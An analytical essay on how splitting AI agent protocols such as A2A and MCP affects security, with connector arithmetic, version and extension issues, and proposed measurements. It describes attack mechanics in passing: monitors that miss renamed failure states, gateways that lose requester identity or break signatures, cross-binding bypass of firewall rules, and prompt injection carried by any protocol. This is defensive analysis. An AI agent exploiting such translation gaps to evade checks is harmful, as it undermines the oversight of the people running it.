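A2A's version 1.0 changed the message format. For example, the task state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and messages no longer label each piece of content with its kind. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a company that upgrades gradually will have three of the four possible combinations of old and new messages and software running at once. A security monitor that looks for the exact word "failed" could miss every failure in the new format without anyone noticing until they checked.

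A2A's official libraries also adopt new versions of the specification at different times. The JavaScript library reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification. The libraries have a compatibility mode for the previous version, 0.3, and in Python this mode covers all three of A2A's "bindings", which are ways to make the same request. Software built with the Python library can therefore receive the same request in six forms, and each form needs the same permission checks.

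### Extensions that only some programs support

MCP's maintainers now prefer to put additional features, such as support for long-running tasks, in optional extensions, each with its own version number. This should help security, because a server that only sends email doesn't need code for anything else. But a program can support any combination of extensions. Ten extensions allow 1,024 combinations, even ignoring versions, and nobody will test them all.

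The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows how an extension can harm even people who don't need it. It let attackers read passwords and keys from web servers' memory, and it was in the code for an optional extension to the encryption protocol TLS. Most websites had no use for that extension, but OpenSSL, the most popular TLS library, had switched it on by default. MCP's library maintainers can avoid this by leaving every extension off until a developer asks for it, though safeguards that everyone needs still belong in the core specification.

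### Separate directories and national rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft review servers separately, so the developer of an email server may have to pass three sets of checks with different rules. Private A2A registries can also set their own entry conditions because, as Rijo notes, the A2A specification doesn't define how a registry should work. *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) shows that a small omission can keep an agent out. A2A's maintainers plan to consolidate the work on registries, according to the Linux Foundation.

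National rules have not split the protocols so far. Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A, which began at Google. China's draft guide on agents and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may require different safeguards, but a company can often meet both with the same message format. A government would cause a deeper split if it required its own protocol or allowed agents to connect only to agents in a national registry. A separate identity system for each country would be particularly harmful, because an agent could no longer check whom it was dealing with in another country.

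### What a split costs

With ten hosts and a hundred tools, one shared protocol requires 110 implementations instead of 1,000 separate connectors. If there are three protocols and each host supports only one, every tool must support all three to work with all ten hosts, so the total is 10 + 3 × 100, or 310. That is still far fewer than 1,000, but nearly three times as many implementations to secure as with one protocol. The total also depends on whether the tools or the hosts support the extra protocols.

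| Arrangement | Calculation | Implementations |
|---|---|---|
| No standard | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
| One protocol | 10 + 100 | 110 |
| Three protocols, every tool supports all | 10 + 3 × 100 | 310 |
| Three protocols, every host supports all | 3 × 10 + 100 | 130 |
| Three protocols, one gateway between each pair | 10 + 100 + 3 | 113 |
| Three protocols with two versions each, every tool supports all | 10 + 6 × 100 | 610 |
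| Ten protocols, one for each host, every tool supports all | 10 + 10 × 100 | 1,010 |

Supporting several protocols would take much less total work if hosts did it rather than tools, because there are fewer hosts. The companies that make hosts also tend to have paid security staff, unlike the volunteer who publishes an email server. If protocols multiply, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could spare everyone else most of the work by supporting more than one.

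The table overstates the work in one way. Most developers use an official library, so much of the security code is written once per library rather than once per tool. A2A has six official libraries. If three protocols had six each, their maintainers would have 18 libraries to fix when researchers found a new kind of attack. Tool developers would then have to install an update for each library they use, so those using three would have more chances to miss one.

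Adform's technology chief estimates that building a set of custom connections to the platforms that sell ad space takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. This is the only estimate in working days, and it comes from one executive talking about one industry, but a saving of that size would leave more time for security.

### Attacks at the points of translation

Without a single standard, a gateway that translates between protocols seems to be the easiest way to connect agents. But it is an attractive target for attackers, because it handles everyone's messages and often holds credentials for both sides.

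Translating between two protocols can introduce security flaws even if both protocols are sound. Many large websites, for example, have a front server that accepts visitors' requests in HTTP/2 and translates them into the older HTTP/1.1 for the servers behind it. In 2021 the security researcher James Kettle showed that careless translation let an attacker hide a second request inside the first. The front server handled the two as a single request, but the server behind it processed them separately, so the hidden request could bypass the front server's checks or interfere with another visitor's session.

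When an agent gateway translates a request between protocols, it can lose the identity of the requester as well as the length of the request. Suppose a carrier's agent receives a job over A2A and passes it through a gateway to an MCP server. If the gateway logs in with its own credentials, the MCP server can identify the gateway but not the agent or the user behind it. A2A already doesn't preserve the user's identity when one agent delegates to another, and the gateway would add a second place where it can be lost.

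A gateway that translates a signed payment permission into another format makes the signature invalid, because the signature covers the data as the user approved it. The gateway can send the original along with the translation, in which case the recipient has to check that the two match. Or it can sign the translation itself, and the recipient has to trust the gateway instead of the user's signature. The first method is safer, but a rushed developer may well choose the second because it requires less work from the recipient.

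Translation can cause problems within a single protocol too. A2A's three bindings are meant to be equivalent, but a company's firewall might block a request to cancel a task in one binding and let the same request through in another. Xiong and colleagues list convergence of the bindings among A2A's open questions.

### The choice of the weakest venue

Rules also become uneven when several groups write them. AdCP requires publishers to register their sales agents publicly and buyers to check a publisher's domain to see what those agents may sell, according to PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol divides advertising industry on agentic AI standards*. A fraudulent seller who can't pass that check will look for a protocol or marketplace without it.

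This already happens with browser extensions. Malicious extensions stayed in Microsoft's store long after Google had removed their counterparts. The attackers may not have planned this, but they had no reason to leave a store that still accepted them. Agent directories could prevent this by telling each other what they remove, even if their rules differ.

Differences between protocols' security rules matter less if hosts enforce their own rules. A host could require a verified domain from every seller's agent, whichever protocol the agent uses. The user's protection would then no longer depend on the weakest protocol.

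### The case for variety

When everyone uses the same protocol, a flaw in it can affect them all at once. In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued that one worm could infect most personal computers because nearly all of them ran Microsoft Windows. MCP has a milder version of the same problem. Its official libraries share a design, so all of them contain the unchecked launch command that OX Security found.

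If protocols' flaws are independent, having several of them instead of one makes a complete failure much rarer but partial failures more common. Suppose each protocol has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. With one protocol, there is a 10% chance that every host and tool is exposed. With three, the chance that all of them have a flaw in the same year is only 0.1%. A host that supports one protocol still faces a 10% risk, but a tool that supports all three faces a 27% risk, because a flaw in any of them exposes it. Most of the added risk falls on tools, whose developers usually have the least money for security.

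Different protocols would also share some flaws, because most rely on TLS, many use OAuth, and the same few models process their messages. A prompt injection that works on a model will often work whichever protocol delivers it.

Heartbleed suggests that using several independent libraries for one protocol is a better way to get the benefits of variety than using several protocols. The flaw was in the OpenSSL library, not in TLS itself, so websites whose servers used Microsoft's own TLS code were unaffected. Google and the OpenBSD project each developed their own version of OpenSSL afterward, and both still worked with every existing website. Independent libraries limit the damage from a coding mistake without requiring any tool to support three protocols, but they don't help if the mistake is in the specification.

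Rival protocols are more useful as experiments. ANP, for instance, has end-to-end encryption and an identity system that doesn't depend on a central operator. If the identity system works, A2A's maintainers could use it to add the chain of identity that A2A lacks. A2A absorbed ACP after only five months, so an experiment doesn't have to split the ecosystem permanently.

Variety might also push a protocol's maintainers to listen to users, who can leave if they are ignored. For MCP, this is the weakest of the three arguments for variety, because a rival could hardly succeed without support from the main hosts. It is stronger for A2A, whose position is less settled.

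### Do strict rules drive developers away?

MCP's early success seems to support the fear that competition between protocols weakens security. Credal's *What happened to A2A Protocol?* argues that developers needed days to learn A2A but could use MCP to connect Claude to services such as GitHub in under ten minutes. Companies then adopted MCP without the safeguards that A2A's designers had considered essential. MCP's first release didn't require a login for remote servers.

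The comparison between MCP and A2A is weaker evidence than Credal suggests. MCP came out five months before A2A and does a different job. Much of the difficulty in learning A2A came from coordinating several agents, not from security. Credal also sells a product for using MCP securely, so it has an interest in describing MCP as popular and unsafe.

OAuth is better evidence, since its two versions did the same job. Many developers found version 1.0's signatures hard to get right, and version 2.0 spread widely without requiring them. But those developers objected to the work, and stricter rules don't always create more of it. Many more websites adopted encryption after Let's Encrypt made it free and automatic. Developers still choose the installer pnpm, although it blocks more by default than npm does. MCP's new method of registering clients is both safer than the old one and easier for server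 developers.

Strict rules are therefore most likely to drive developers away when they add work and another protocol reaches the same users. MCP's maintainers can partly control how much work their rules add. No rival currently reaches the users of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as easily, so the maintainers can be stricter than they have been with little risk of losing developers.

Developers who dislike a rule in MCP can also avoid agent protocols altogether. A coding agent can run a company's command-line program or call its web service directly. MCP's approval rules then don't apply, and the host has no MCP tool descriptions to check. A rule that pushed many developers to do this would look successful in MCP's own figures, because the remaining servers would be safer on average. Host makers could reduce this risk by asking for the same approval before an agent sends an email, whether the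 agent uses MCP or a command line.

### How to measure a split

Counts of each protocol's published files can mislead, though they are easy to make. In September 2026, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* listed 421 providers, 258 of them with conforming cards. *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026) reported 934 conforming cards by November.

This may be weaker evidence of rapid convergence on one format than it appears, because most of the companies in Lane's series have a generic card that their documentation provider publishes for them, with a single skill that directs agents to the documentation. The marketplace OpenSea is an exception, as Lane (2026) explains in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*. A few documentation companies could therefore add hundreds of conforming cards without any new agent doing any work.

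Five other measurements would be more useful:

- **Successful connections.** Researchers could pick clients and agents from different makers at random and have each pair log in and complete a simple task. A falling success rate would be the most direct sign of fragmentation.
- **Versions in use.** Wang and colleagues' test of MCP servers, repeated every month, would show how long old versions survive. It should also cover servers that require a login.
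- **Protocols per tool.** The developers of popular tools could report how many protocols and versions they maintain. The connector arithmetic predicts that their security work grows roughly in line with that number.
- **Translated calls.** Gateway operators could publish what share of calls they translate, and how often the original user's identity reaches the other side.
- **Time to repair.** After a serious flaw, researchers could measure how many days pass before 90% of the servers in each protocol and directory have the fix.

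The last two would show whether a split was harming security. An ecosystem with four protocols that are all patched within a week could be safer than one with a single protocol whose old servers stay unpatched for a year.
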